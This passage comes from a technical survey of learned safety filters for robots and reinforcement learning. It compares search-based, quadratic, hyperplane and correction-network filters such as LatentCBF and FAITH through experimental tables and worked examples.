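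| 3,800 | out of memory | 3.96 ms |
| 7,600 | out of memory | 9.60 ms |

With the largest batch each method could handle, direct scoring is about 3,000 times as fast per candidate as using the world model. The world model has 19 million parameters and must process the full encoding for every candidate, while the critic is a small network with three layers of 512 units.

Nakamura and colleagues ran their filter 15 times a second, which allows 67 milliseconds per control step. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) describes this rate as a common low-frequency baseline for robot policies. In that time, the filter could score only about 17 candidates through the world model, too few for even one finely spaced line. Scoring all 7,600 candidates directly takes about a seventh of the step.

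In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the vision-language-action model π0.5 controls real robots at a faster 50 actions a second, or 20 milliseconds per step. LatentCBF's search would take about half of that time. π0.5 needs 76 milliseconds to produce actions, so it plans 50 at a time. A filter that checks every action against the latest images can't spread its computation over many steps like this.

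### The simulated car

The first test used a simulated car with a single control, its turn rate. The car had to pass two round obstacles with a narrow gap between them, and the filter saw only an image of the scene and the car's heading. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations and avoided a collision in only 41% of runs. With one control, the search needed 27 candidates: 25 evenly spaced turn rates plus the actions proposed by the task policy and the safety actor.

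The researchers compared this search with a switching filter like LatentCBF's predecessor. The table gives the average change to the turn rate, which ranges from −2 to 2, and the share of 100 runs without a collision.

| Filter | Classifier margin: change | Safe runs | Smooth margin: change | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 | 97% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Search, fraction 0.7 | 1.3 | 96% | 1.3 | 100% |
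| Search, fraction 0.95 | 1.3 | 97% | 1.1 | 100% |

Raising the fraction made the corrections smaller with a smooth margin but, as the bag example suggests, had no visible effect on their size with a classifier margin.

The paper's headline result is that the search made interventions 45% smoother, with an average of 1.1 against 2.0 for the switching filter with the same smooth critic. Compared with the search on a classifier margin, the improvement is only about 15%, and the standard deviations are around 1. The averages also leave out steps where the filter changed nothing. A stricter filter tends to intervene earlier and more often, so smaller corrections may not mean less interference overall.

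### The bag of sweets

The hardware test used a task from Nakamura and colleagues, in which the arm must pick up an open bag of small round sweets without spilling them. In the first experiment, the arm already held the bag by its closed end and followed a fixed diagonal path upward, which always spilled the sweets without a filter. The switching filter allowed little movement in any direction. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the movement, so the arm slid the bag along the table.

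This experiment also tested the mixed training data. A version of LatentCBF whose critic had learned only from the safety actor moved erratically and spilled the sweets in two of ten lifts. Ten lifts are too few for a precise estimate, but this version used the same smooth margin and the same search, so the difference in training is the likely cause.

In the second experiment, a learned task policy controlled the arm. The researchers had deliberately trained the policy on both safe grasps at the open end and unsafe ones at the closed end. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. A *stall* is a trial in which the arm neither spills the sweets nor lifts the bag.

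| Filter | Success from start 1 (usually unsafe) | Start 2 (usually safe) | Start 3 (mixed) | Success overall | Spills | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Switching, smooth margin | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Search, classifier margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| LatentCBF (search, smooth margin) | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

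All three filters prevented every spill in 60 trials, though the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%. With the switching filter and the search with a classifier margin, the arm stalled in trials where it would otherwise have spilled. Only the search with a smooth margin helped the arm finish its task more often, raising the success rate from 38% to 80%.

Most of that gain came from the first starting position, where LatentCBF guided the arm to a safe grasp every time. From the third, it stalled in 60% of trials. The researchers explain that the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions missing from the task policy's training data, and the policy could not continue from there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem for vision-language-action models. Even a small, safe correction can leave the robot in a situation its policy hasn't learned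 to handle, so the nearest acceptable action is not always the best one for the task.

### A filter that reads its safety rules as text

LatentCBF learns one kind of failure, and a new safety rule would require new labels and training. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues presented in August 2026 takes the rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. The vision-language part of π0.5 encodes the sentence together with two camera images and the arm's position. The same action in the same scene can then score high under one rule and low under another.

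In tests with one forbidden object and one allowed object, the simulated arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of grasping trials and the allowed one in 74%. The critic had therefore learned to use the sentence, but far from perfectly.

The critic avoids LatentCBF's cliff because the simulator supplied exact distances to the obstacles during training. A real robot would need another source of margins. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on whether images showed a failure, and the most accurate recognised only 56% of the failures. Even a perfectly accurate model would give yes-or-no answers, and converting these into one positive and one negative constant would recreate the cliff.

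The filter draws its candidates at random instead of along lines. It samples 100 variations of the task action and, for stacking blocks, another 100 actions from the safety actor, whose average action is the fallback. The drawback of random variations is that each one changes all seven controls, even if only one needed to change. With a spread of 0.1 per control, a typical variation moves the action by about 0.26 in total.

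### Choosing among candidates or executing the safety actor's action

Tabbara and colleagues compared their search with executing the safety actor's output after a rejection. They tested both on the same 50 scenes per task, with encoded images and with the simulator's exact state. In each pair below, the first figure is for the search and the second is for the safety actor. Success doesn't require avoiding collisions, so the unfiltered arm could succeed in every grasping trial while hitting a forbidden object in 76% of them.

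| Task and measure | No filter | Exact state: search / actor | Images: search / actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping: block delivered | 100% | 60% / 56% | 40% / 46% |
| Grasping: collisions | 76% | 46% / 60% | 46% / 44% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% / 4.7% | 6.4% / 5.3% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 48% / 38% | 72% / 66% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% / 54% | 52% / 33% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% / 98% | 80% / 86% |
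| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% / 94% | 64% / 36% |

The search did at least as well on task success in six of the eight comparisons. The safety actor had fewer collisions in three of four, as expected, since it aims for the highest score while the search accepts anything above the threshold. With 50 scenes, most of these could be due to chance. Two of the clearest differences are in stacking from images, where the search completed more three-block stacks and kept four blocks in the correct order more often. But with exact states, the safety actor kept three blocks in order more reliably.

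Under both rules, the arm still collided in 38% to 72% of the grasping and wiping trials. In grasping, the search had the same collision rate with exact states as with images, so poor vision can't be the only cause. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the safety actor often steered away from one and into the other.

The search was also too slow for real time. It took about 220 milliseconds per step, while the control step lasted only 50, so the simulator had to wait. Switching to the safety actor took 43 milliseconds. Encoding the images took 42 of the search's 220 milliseconds, and a single run of the critic took less than half a millisecond. The remaining 180 or so milliseconds are about what 200 candidates would need if the program generated and scored them one after another. LatentCBF's timings suggest that scoring them as a batch would remove most of this delay. Tabbara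 and colleagues propose using fewer candidates or training a network to output the nearest safe action.

### When the encoding leaves out the danger

No search can make up for information missing from the encoding. If a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same encoding, the critic gives each candidate the same score in both states. In the grasping task, the outside camera could not show whether the arm was touching an obstacle or only overlapped it in the image. When the filter performed badly, this was the main reason.

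The encoder can also discard details that the cameras captured. π0.5 describes each scene with 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, and the language-conditioned filter averages them into one list. Tabbara and colleagues tried training a layer to combine the lists selectively. In grasping, the layer raised contact with allowed objects from 74% to 84% without increasing contact with forbidden ones, but in wiping it raised both. It would also increase the memory needed for stored training data from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes, because the program would have to keep all 968 lists for every step.

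*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides a way to measure this loss. The method groups similar encodings and actions into cells and counts the safe examples that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 200 out of 1,000 safe examples do, the *overlap* is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then reject at least 20% of the safe examples to reject all the unsafe ones.

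They compared three designs in a simulated navigation task. The first adds a safety classifier to a finished world model, much as LatentCBF adds its margin and critic. The second also trains the world model on the safety labels, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. This encoder can recover details that the world model's encoder drops, provided the cameras captured them.

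Mootz and colleagues chose each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses the scores of known unsafe actions to limit the chance of accepting a new one. The limit holds for any encoder if the new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the known ones. The limit applies to a filter that judges one proposal per step and hands over to a backup policy if it rejects that proposal. If the limit were 5% and the filter's errors were independent, a search through 100 unsafe candidates could accept at least one about 99% of the time.

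## Shaping the critic so that the search is easy

An ordinary neural network's score can vary across actions in almost any way, so the filters described so far have to check up to thousands of candidate actions. Engineers can instead restrict the network before training so that its acceptable actions always form a simple region, such as a disc or one side of a straight line. A solver can then calculate the nearest acceptable action. The answer is exact for the learned score, but that score can still be wrong, and the restriction makes an accurate score harder to learn.

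### The linear safety layer of 2018

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the simplest region of this kind. Their method keeps a measured signal c(s), such as a position, at or below a limit C. A small network g reads the state and returns one number per control, which predicts the signal one step later:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Since the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest acceptable action has a formula:

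a = a_proposed − μ · g(s),  μ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g(s) · a_proposed − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) }

Suppose a ball is at 0.85 and must not pass 0.9. The policy proposes a velocity of (1.0, 0.5), and g is (0.1, 0). The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 too far, so μ = 0.05/0.01 = 5. The corrected velocity is (0.5, 0.5), so the ball approaches the limit more slowly but keeps its sideways speed. With several limits, the formula is exact only if at most one requires a correction at a time.

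Dalal and colleagues first searched an unrestricted network by gradient descent. This also produced safe corrections, but it was slow and numerically unstable and could get stuck in local minima. With the linear layer, a standard learning algorithm never violated a constraint in ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. The network g had ten hidden units and learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions.

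The layer predicts only one step ahead. Its formula also predicts no change when the action is zero, although a drifting spaceship (one of the test tasks) keeps moving without thrust. The researchers compensated by setting the limits slightly inside the real walls. A fast car that takes many steps to stop would need a much larger gap, or a score that accounts for later steps.

### Three conditions for a safe score

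He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, combine a long-range score with a convenient shape. They reverse the usual sign, so lower scores are safer and an action passes if it scores zero or less. A *state-action control barrier function* is a score Q(s, a) paired with a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. S is not empty, and every state in it satisfies the constraints.
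2. In every state in S, at least one permitted action scores zero or less.
3. From any state in S, every permitted action that scores zero or less leads to another state in S.

A system that starts in S therefore stays there, by the same step-by-step argument as with an exact worst-margin critic.

An exact worst-margin critic meets these conditions once its sign is reversed, but so do many other functions. The score does not have to measure a distance, and S can be smaller than the full set of recoverable states. This leaves some freedom to choose a score that is easy to search.

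### A quadratic score and a worked example

He and colleagues use the form

Q(s, a) = q(s) + p(s) · a + aᵀM(s)a

Three networks take the state as input and output the number q, the vector p and the matrix M. The program computes M as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, so aᵀM(s)a is a sum of squares and is never negative. This makes the score *convex* in the action. Because lower scores are safer, the acceptable actions then form one region without gaps, as they would with a concave score if higher were safer. The score can still depend on the state in any way the networks can represent.

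The filter solves

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖²  subject to  Q(s, a) ≤ 0 and the limits on each control

The paper calls this a convex quadratic program, although strictly that term is for problems with only linear constraints, and this one also has a quadratic constraint. Because the problem is convex, any local solution a solver finds is also a global solution.

For example, suppose a driver enters a bend with steering at 0.2 and no brake, and the networks output q = 0.41, p = (−1.2, −0.6) and the identity matrix for M. With steering x and brake y, the score is

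Q = x² + y² − 1.2x − 0.6y + 0.41 = (x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.3)² − 0.04

The acceptable actions form a disc with its centre at (0.6, 0.3) and a radius of 0.2. The driver's action scores 0.21, so the filter rejects it. It is 0.5 from the centre, so the nearest acceptable action is 0.3 away, in the direction (0.8, 0.6):

(0.2, 0) + 0.3 · (0.8, 0.6) = (0.44, 0.18)

This action scores exactly zero. If M stretched the disc into an ellipse, the solver would have to find the nearest point numerically, but that point would still be unique.

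### Making room for errors in the score

To train the networks, He and colleagues need a model of the dynamics. They first linearise it to find a small set of states that a simple controller can keep safe. For each sampled state and action, they use the full model to compute the next state, then find the best sequence of actions that ends in this set. They use the worst constraint value along the way as the target score.

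The networks fit these targets imperfectly. If their error never exceeds Δ, a stricter target can keep the filter safe. This target gives the best action in every state of S a true score of −λ or lower, where λ is at least 2Δ. The filter then accepts only actions with a learned score of −λ + Δ or lower. The best action always passes, because its learned score is at most Δ above its true score. Any action that passes has a true score of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is zero or less. Larger errors therefore require a larger λ, which usually means a smaller set S.

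### The inverted pendulum

The researchers tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum between elastic walls, controlled only by the torque at its base. They started it from 551 states near the border of the safe set and ran it for 50 steps of 50 milliseconds each. The figures in the table come from the extended preprint, *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023), and are for a network that imitates a planner. "Allowance" means the stricter target and threshold described above.

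| Filter | Starts without a violation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 0.02 ms |
| Score of the state only, searched through the model | 63.5% | 2.3 ms |
| Unrestricted state-action score | 65.2% | 2.5 ms |
| Quadratic score | 70.1% | 1.0 ms |
| Unrestricted score with allowance | 96.9% | 2.1 ms |
| Quadratic score with allowance | 100% | 0.9 ms |

With the quadratic score but no allowance, the pendulum still broke a limit from 30% of the starting states, even though the filter's optimisation problem was convex. A convex problem can be solved exactly, but the solution can still be unsafe if the learned constraint is wrong. Adding the allowance removed all these violations, as well as all violations with two other controllers.

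With the allowance, the quadratic score was safer than the unrestricted one, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to the solver's poor solutions for the unrestricted score. All the filters ran far faster than the control step required. A planner that looked seven steps ahead was also safe from every start but took about 38 milliseconds. With only one control, the acceptable set is an interval, so the experiment provides little evidence about searches over many controls.

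### Removing the model, and the quadratic form with it

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes the model from training too, so the method needs no model at any stage. The table compares the original method with the reinforcement-learning version.

| Step | Original method | Model-free version |
|---|---|---|
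| Find a small safe set to start from | linearised model | not needed |
| Get the next state | computed from the model | read from a recorded transition |
| Compute the target score | best action sequence in the model | Bellman equation with learned scores |
| Choose the action | convex quadratic program | general nonlinear program |

The new version, in the last row, also replaces the quadratic critic with an ordinary network of three hidden layers, so the solver can again stop at a local solution.

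The training uses the undiscounted worst-margin equation, which has false solutions. He et al. prove that any exact solution that accepts at least one action somewhere is still a valid barrier function. False solutions that meet this condition only make the filter more cautious, so they add a training term that favours less cautious solutions. They give no guarantee for the learned critic, because the undiscounted update is not a contraction and its errors can grow without limit. An alternative version learns from a safe expert controller and has a guarantee if its errors are bounded.

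They tested the reinforcement-learning version on a simulated vehicle that steers and accelerates among four obstacles. The comparison filter used a learned dynamics model and a score that depended only on the state. The table gives the share of 141 starting states from which the vehicle broke no constraint.

| Controller | No filter | Filter with a learned model | Model-free filter |
|---|---|---|---|
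| Hand-written, ignores obstacles | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Hand-written, avoids obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Learned, ignores obstacles | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| Learned, with penalties for violations | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

The researchers suggest that the comparison filter did worse because errors in its dynamics model added to errors in its score. The model-free filter and its controller took 2.2 to 2.6 milliseconds per step, so searching a score of unrestricted form was fast enough with two controls. The model-free filter's critic had learned from a million random samples, and collecting such data inevitably involves safety violations.

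### Left or right, but not both

A convex set contains every action between any two of its members, so it cannot represent two separate acceptable regions. In the earlier example of a car heading for an obstacle, the car can safely steer from −0.9 to −0.5 or from 0.2 to 0.6. A convex set that contains actions from both ranges also contains the unsafe actions between them, including the driver's proposal of 0. A filter that uses a convex set must therefore exclude one of the two ranges to be safe.

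Training does not necessarily make this choice well. If steering samples are spread evenly over the whole range, the least-squares convex quadratic fit to this score is a straight line. With the sign reversed, the line is roughly 0.13 + 0.23a, so a filter using it would accept all steering to the left of −0.56. The filter would correct the driver's 0 to −0.56, which is safe, but it would also accept full left, which takes the car half a metre past its limit.

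The allowance for errors can't repair this. Steering at −0.7 leaves 1 metre to spare, and steering at 0.4 leaves 40 centimetres. A convex score that was right about both would show at least 78 centimetres to spare at −0.3, which lies between them, but steering at −0.3 is actually 1 metre on the wrong side. Even if the network spreads this gap of 1.78 metres evenly over the three actions, it is wrong by 89 centimetres at each. The guarantee then holds only if the best action leaves at least 1.78 metres to spare, and the best action leaves only 1 metre.

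He and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic form makes errors larger and the filter more cautious. Their preprint shows that a valid quadratic score always exists if the action enters the dynamics linearly and the system can be stabilised near its resting point. But that score may cover only a small safe set, and other systems may have no valid quadratic score.

### Why a straight cut is often enough

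Despite this limitation, a very simple constraint can be accurate when the control steps are short. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, consider systems whose state changes at a rate f(s) + G(s)a. Many machines driven by forces or torques have this form. The rate at which any smooth safety value V changes is then

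∇V · f(s) + (∇V · G(s)) · a

This is linear in the action, so a limit on how fast V may fall splits the action space along a flat boundary, or *hyperplane*. With two controls, the boundary is a straight line.

The choice between left and right then depends mostly on the state. A car slightly to one side of an obstacle's centre line gets a boundary that favours steering to that side. On the centre line, V has a kink and either boundary would work, but the union of the two acceptable regions is not convex. Longer control steps make the problem worse, because a single action commits the car to one side.

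Lavanakul and colleagues train a network to output the hyperplane directly. One version learns from a known safe set, and its filter came close to one based on the true dynamics. The other uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need a known safe set. Two designs from 2026 develop this idea further.

### Deep QP Safety Filter: learning the slope of the safety value

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, learn the hyperplane from a worst-margin value. One network outputs V(s), with higher values safer. A second predicts how fast V will change under each action, in the linear form w(s) · a + k(s). Its training target is roughly the change in V over a recorded step divided by the length of the step, so it needs no dynamics model. The filter finds the action nearest to the proposal that satisfies

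w(s) · a + k(s) + α · V(s) ≥ 0

The setting α limits how fast safety may fall, much as γ does in the racing filter of Oh and colleagues. At 30 steps per second, γ = 0.7 corresponds to α = 9.

The linear form also helps during training. If each control has its own range, the action that raises V fastest sets every control to one end of its range. The program can therefore compute the maximum over next actions exactly, without a safety actor that might get stuck. During training, the discount factor per step rises from about 0.90 to 0.9999.

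Sue and colleagues first tested their method on a double integrator, where the learned values closely matched the exact solution for step lengths from 5 to 100 milliseconds. They then combined the filter with a standard learning algorithm on a double pendulum and on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. They compared this combination with the same algorithm used alone, with a penalty for violations, with the hyperplane filter of Lavanakul and colleagues, and with a switching filter. With the new filter, the algorithm learned faster, reached higher rewards and had significantly fewer failures. Hopper's foot hits the ground abruptly, which breaks the assumption of smooth dynamics, so this result suggests that the method tolerates some departure from its theory.

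When no permitted action satisfies the constraint, the filter executes the action with the fastest predicted increase in V. After training, the constraint had a solution in every one of a million filter calls on each of three simpler systems, but it had none in 0.23% of calls on Hopper, about once in 430 steps. With exact values, the constraint could lack a solution only in an irrecoverable state. These counts do not measure safety, because the constraint can be wrong even when it has a solution.

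### Dyna-SAuR: a policy that chooses the cut

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents a filter called Dyna-SAuR, which learns the hyperplane by trial and error. Its filter policy outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1, and the filter accepts actions that satisfy

w · a ≥ b,  where w = u/‖u‖ and b = (2‖u‖ − 1) · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The direction of u determines which actions are acceptable, and its length determines how much of the action space they fill. Every control ranges from −1 to 1. For example, with two controls and u = (0.48, 0.64), the length is 0.8, so w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. A proposal of (0, 0) fails the test, and the nearest acceptable action is 0.84 · (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.50, 0.67).

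Here the critic scores the vector u instead of the action. The filter policy learns to choose a u with a high score, and a small penalty on the length of u discourages the policy from rejecting more actions than necessary. The final correction is exact, but the policy still learns by gradient ascent on the critic, so it can converge to a poor hyperplane, just as a safety actor can converge to a poor action.

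Unlike Deep QP Safety Filter, Dyna-SAuR needs a learned dynamics model for training, but it doesn't use the model to choose a correction at run time. The filter policy trains only inside this model, where leaving the region of reliable predictions counts as a failure. The real system then collects data with the filter on, and this data makes the model reliable in more situations.

The researchers tested the method on CartPole, a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on Walker, a two-legged robot with six controls. Failures during training were at least a hundred times rarer than with three other methods, not counting failures in the initial data that every method received. On CartPole, the method failed at most once in each of ten runs. On Walker, its return matched that of an established safe-learning method but hardly improved over time, which the researchers attribute to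 slow exploration. A model-based method without a filter achieved a higher return on both tasks.

The formula for b proved essential, because the policy failed to learn a reliable filter for CartPole when it output both w and b directly, as in the method of Lavanakul and colleagues. Many pairs of w and b describe the same hyperplane, and other pairs describe hyperplanes that miss the permitted actions. With the new formula, every hyperplane passes through the permitted range, so the filter always has an action it accepts, even in an irrecoverable state where no action is safe.

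## Training a network to do the search: FAITH

Linear and quadratic constraints make the search easy by limiting what the filter can represent. FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Amazon published in 2026, leaves the critic unrestricted and trains a network to turn any proposed action into a nearby acceptable one. After training, the filter runs this network once per control step, without comparing candidate actions. The main test uses a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints.

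FAITH uses a worst-margin critic with the sign reversed. Its score Q(s, a) is the *peak harm*, the worst violation if the robot takes action a now and the best possible actions afterwards. A negative score means no violation will occur. An action is acceptable if Q(s, a) + δ ≤ 0, where δ is a safety margin.

### A network that outputs the correction

The correction network Δ receives the state and the proposed action, and outputs a change to each control:

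a = clip( a_proposed + Δ(s, a_proposed) )

The clip function keeps each control within its permitted range. Training minimises the average of

‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ · max{ 0, Q(s, a) + δ }

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that fail the safety condition. The network starts out changing almost nothing, and the weight λ grows during training. Training uses a mixture of recorded and random actions as proposals.

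In the earlier steering example, a car is heading for an obstacle, the driver proposes 0, and the nearest acceptable action is 0.2. Between these two actions, the predicted harm falls evenly from 0.4 metres to zero, so with δ = 0 the loss is a² + λ · (0.4 − 2a). With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 0.1, where the car still hits the obstacle. With any λ of 0.2 or more, it is lowest at exactly 0.2. Ranking actions by score minus distance could not pick out this action, because that formula keeps rewarding extra safety, whereas FAITH's loss stops rewarding it once an action is acceptable. The smallest weight that works here is twice the length of the correction divided by the slope of the score, so larger weights are needed when the correction is long or the critic's score changes slowly with the action.

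A network's output changes continuously with its input, so it can output an unacceptable action when the acceptable actions form separate regions. In the example, the filter should leave proposals of −0.7 and 0.4 unchanged. As the proposal moves from one to the other, a continuous output must pass through every value in between, including −0.15, which steers the car into the obstacle. Training can make the range of badly corrected proposals very narrow but can't remove it. FAITH does not run the critic after training, so it would not detect such an output, although checking would take only one more network evaluation.

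Like a safety actor, the correction network learns by following the critic's gradient, so it can settle on a poor action. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* reports that actors with random outputs can also get stuck, and that periodically resetting an agent's networks did not help in the task where the researchers tried it.

Before FAITH, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained a network to edit the actions of a reward-seeking policy. Their critic predicts the total cost of future violations, and training adjusts the weight on safety until violations occur no more than about once in 2,000 steps. They measured a correction by how much task reward it was expected to lose, because two similar actions can have very different consequences for a task. Measuring corrections by squared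 distance instead worked well in obstacle-avoidance tasks, but it greatly reduced the return in two racing tasks, and in one of them the car hardly learned at all. FAITH keeps the squared distance and trains the task policy to adapt to the corrections.

### When no action is acceptable

A strong push can leave a humanoid with no way to avoid hitting someone. No action is acceptable in that case, but FAITH's loss still has a minimum. The penalty is positive for every action, so the loss becomes the squared correction plus λ · Q(s, a) and a constant. A large λ therefore favours the action with the least predicted harm, without a separate emergency controller.

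Let a_λ be the action that minimises the loss and a_min the action with the least predicted harm. The loss of a_λ can't be higher than that of a_min, which gives

λ · ( Q(s, a_λ) − Q(s, a_min) ) ≤ ‖a_min − a_proposed‖² ≤ diam(A)²

Here diam(A) is the largest distance between any two permitted actions. Dividing by λ shows that the predicted harm of a_λ exceeds the minimum by at most diam(A)²/λ.

For example, suppose a car will leave the track whatever the driver does. The only control is the brake b, which ranges from 0 to 1, so diam(A) = 1. The driver proposes b = 0. The critic predicts that the car will end up 0.3 + 0.5 · (1 − b)² metres outside the track, so full braking (b = 1) is best. The loss is lowest at b = λ/(λ + 2).

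| Weight λ | Braking chosen | Predicted harm (metres) | Excess over the minimum | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.305 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 0.3002 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The bound gets weaker as controls are added. If every control ranges from −1 to 1, each one adds 4 to diam(A)², for a total of 116 with 29 joints. With λ = 1,000 and harm in metres, the bound would be almost 12 centimetres. The actual excess is much smaller if the least harmful action is close to the proposal. If the two actions differ by 0.1 in every joint, the first inequality limits the excess to 0.3 millimetres.

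The bound holds for an action that minimises the loss exactly, but a trained network only approximates that action. The bound is also on predicted harm, so errors in the critic can make the true excess larger.

### Training the task policy through the filter

A task policy that has never met the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter changes for the worse. FAITH therefore trains the task policy with the filter in place:

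1. The task policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the robot executes the result.
2. The critic, the safety actor and the correction network learn from a large store of past transitions.
3. The task policy learns from the latest filtered trajectories, using the standard algorithm PPO. The filter stays fixed during this update.

PPO credits the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned. The reward contains no safety term. In the six-action racing example, a nearest-action filter replaces proposal A with D, although C is also acceptable. If C earns more reward than D, a policy trained through the filter can learn to propose C, which the filter leaves unchanged.

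This approach relies on a theorem by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They call an action safe if it keeps the system in a recoverable state, and a filter perfect if it leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. They prove that the best return a policy can achieve through a perfect filter equals the best return of any policy that is always safe. This is because the filter executes only safe actions, and the policy can have any safe action executed by proposing it.

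The theorem implies that the best return is the same whether the filter's replacement is the nearest acceptable action, the highest-scoring one or any other safe action. The selection rule therefore matters most for a controller that can't adapt to the filter, such as a human driver or a policy that has finished training.

The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and that the filter never changes. To reach the best return, the learning algorithm must also find the best policy. FAITH's filter changes throughout training, and it can wrongly accept actions that lead to failure or reject safe actions that the best safe policy might need. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not treat the theorem as a guarantee for the trained controller.

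*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* includes tests on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each. A filter that simulated up to 100 steps ahead before accepting an action prevented every violation during training. A filter based on a learned critic allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. With both filters, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

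Even with a perfect filter, the best policy can be hard to learn. In the steering example, an exact nearest-action filter replaces every proposal between −0.15 and 0.2 with 0.2. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which are closer to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

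A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with a policy that is stochastic, as FAITH's is. The penalty significantly improved performance on a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved it on building energy management. It slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles. FAITH omits the penalty, which preserves the objective in the theorem but removes the extra learning signal.

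### Trying the safety actor's actions during training

The critic's training target depends on the least harmful next action, which FAITH gets from a safety actor (the paper calls it a backup actor). Any search of an inaccurate critic, including the actor's, tends to find actions that the critic rates as safer than they are. If the robot never executes those actions, there is no data to correct the error.

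FAITH therefore lets the safety actor control the robot for part of training. It adds the resulting trajectories to the store of past transitions but does not train the task policy on them. If an action that the critic rates as safe leads to a violation, the critic can learn from it. The filter also runs during training, so the robot tries the correction network's choices as well.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the safety actor's trajectories with ordinary filtered ones, the average safety rate over three training runs in their simplest test fell from 100% to 84%. The average and spread are consistent with two runs at 100% and one at about 52%, so a critic trained without the safety actor's trajectories may work well or fail badly.

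In the humanoid experiments, FAITH also penalised the safety actor for choosing actions far from the recorded ones. This keeps the critic's training targets closer to actions whose outcomes are known, much as restricting a search to familiar actions would. FAITH did not measure how much the penalty helped.

FAITH also keeps early violations and near-violations in its store so that the critic can continue to learn from them. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimate of which states are recoverable gets worse and the policy eventually becomes less safe.

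### Results on the double integrator and Safety Gym

In this version of the double integrator, the mass must stay within 1 metre of the centre. The reward is highest 2 metres from the centre, so the task constantly pulls it towards a violation. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with four other methods:

- **RCRL** adapts the weight of a safety penalty while it trains the policy.
- **RC-CRPO** alternates between improving the reward and improving safety.
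- **PPO with a penalty** subtracts a fixed multiple of the current violation from the reward.
- **ROCBF** is a filter based on a simplified model in which the controller sets the velocity directly.

Of the 4,096 test episodes, 350 started in irrecoverable states. In the others, FAITH never violated the limit and had the highest return of the methods that stayed safe. RCRL's results varied widely between training runs, and RC-CRPO crossed the border of the recoverable region. PPO's results depended on the size of the penalty, and ROCBF performed worse because its model ignores the limit on acceleration. From the irrecoverable states, FAITH's average peak harm was 0.15 metres, the same as that of the mathematically optimal controller and of PPO with a penalty weight of 100.

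The second test was the car-circle task from Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. A car with two driven wheels earns reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing a boundary. All starting states were recoverable. FAITH was the only method with no violations.

The table shows how changes to FAITH affected the results. On the double integrator, the optimal controller's return is −219.4.

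| Version | Double integrator: return | Safe episodes | Car: return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| New task policy trained through the finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No trajectories from the safety actor | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Maximum λ doubled | −221.4 | 100% | 17.9 | 100% |
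| Maximum λ halved | −220.5 | 99.99% | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| Maximum λ quartered | −208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |
| Sampling search instead of the correction network | −220.7 | 100% | 18.8 | 96.9% |

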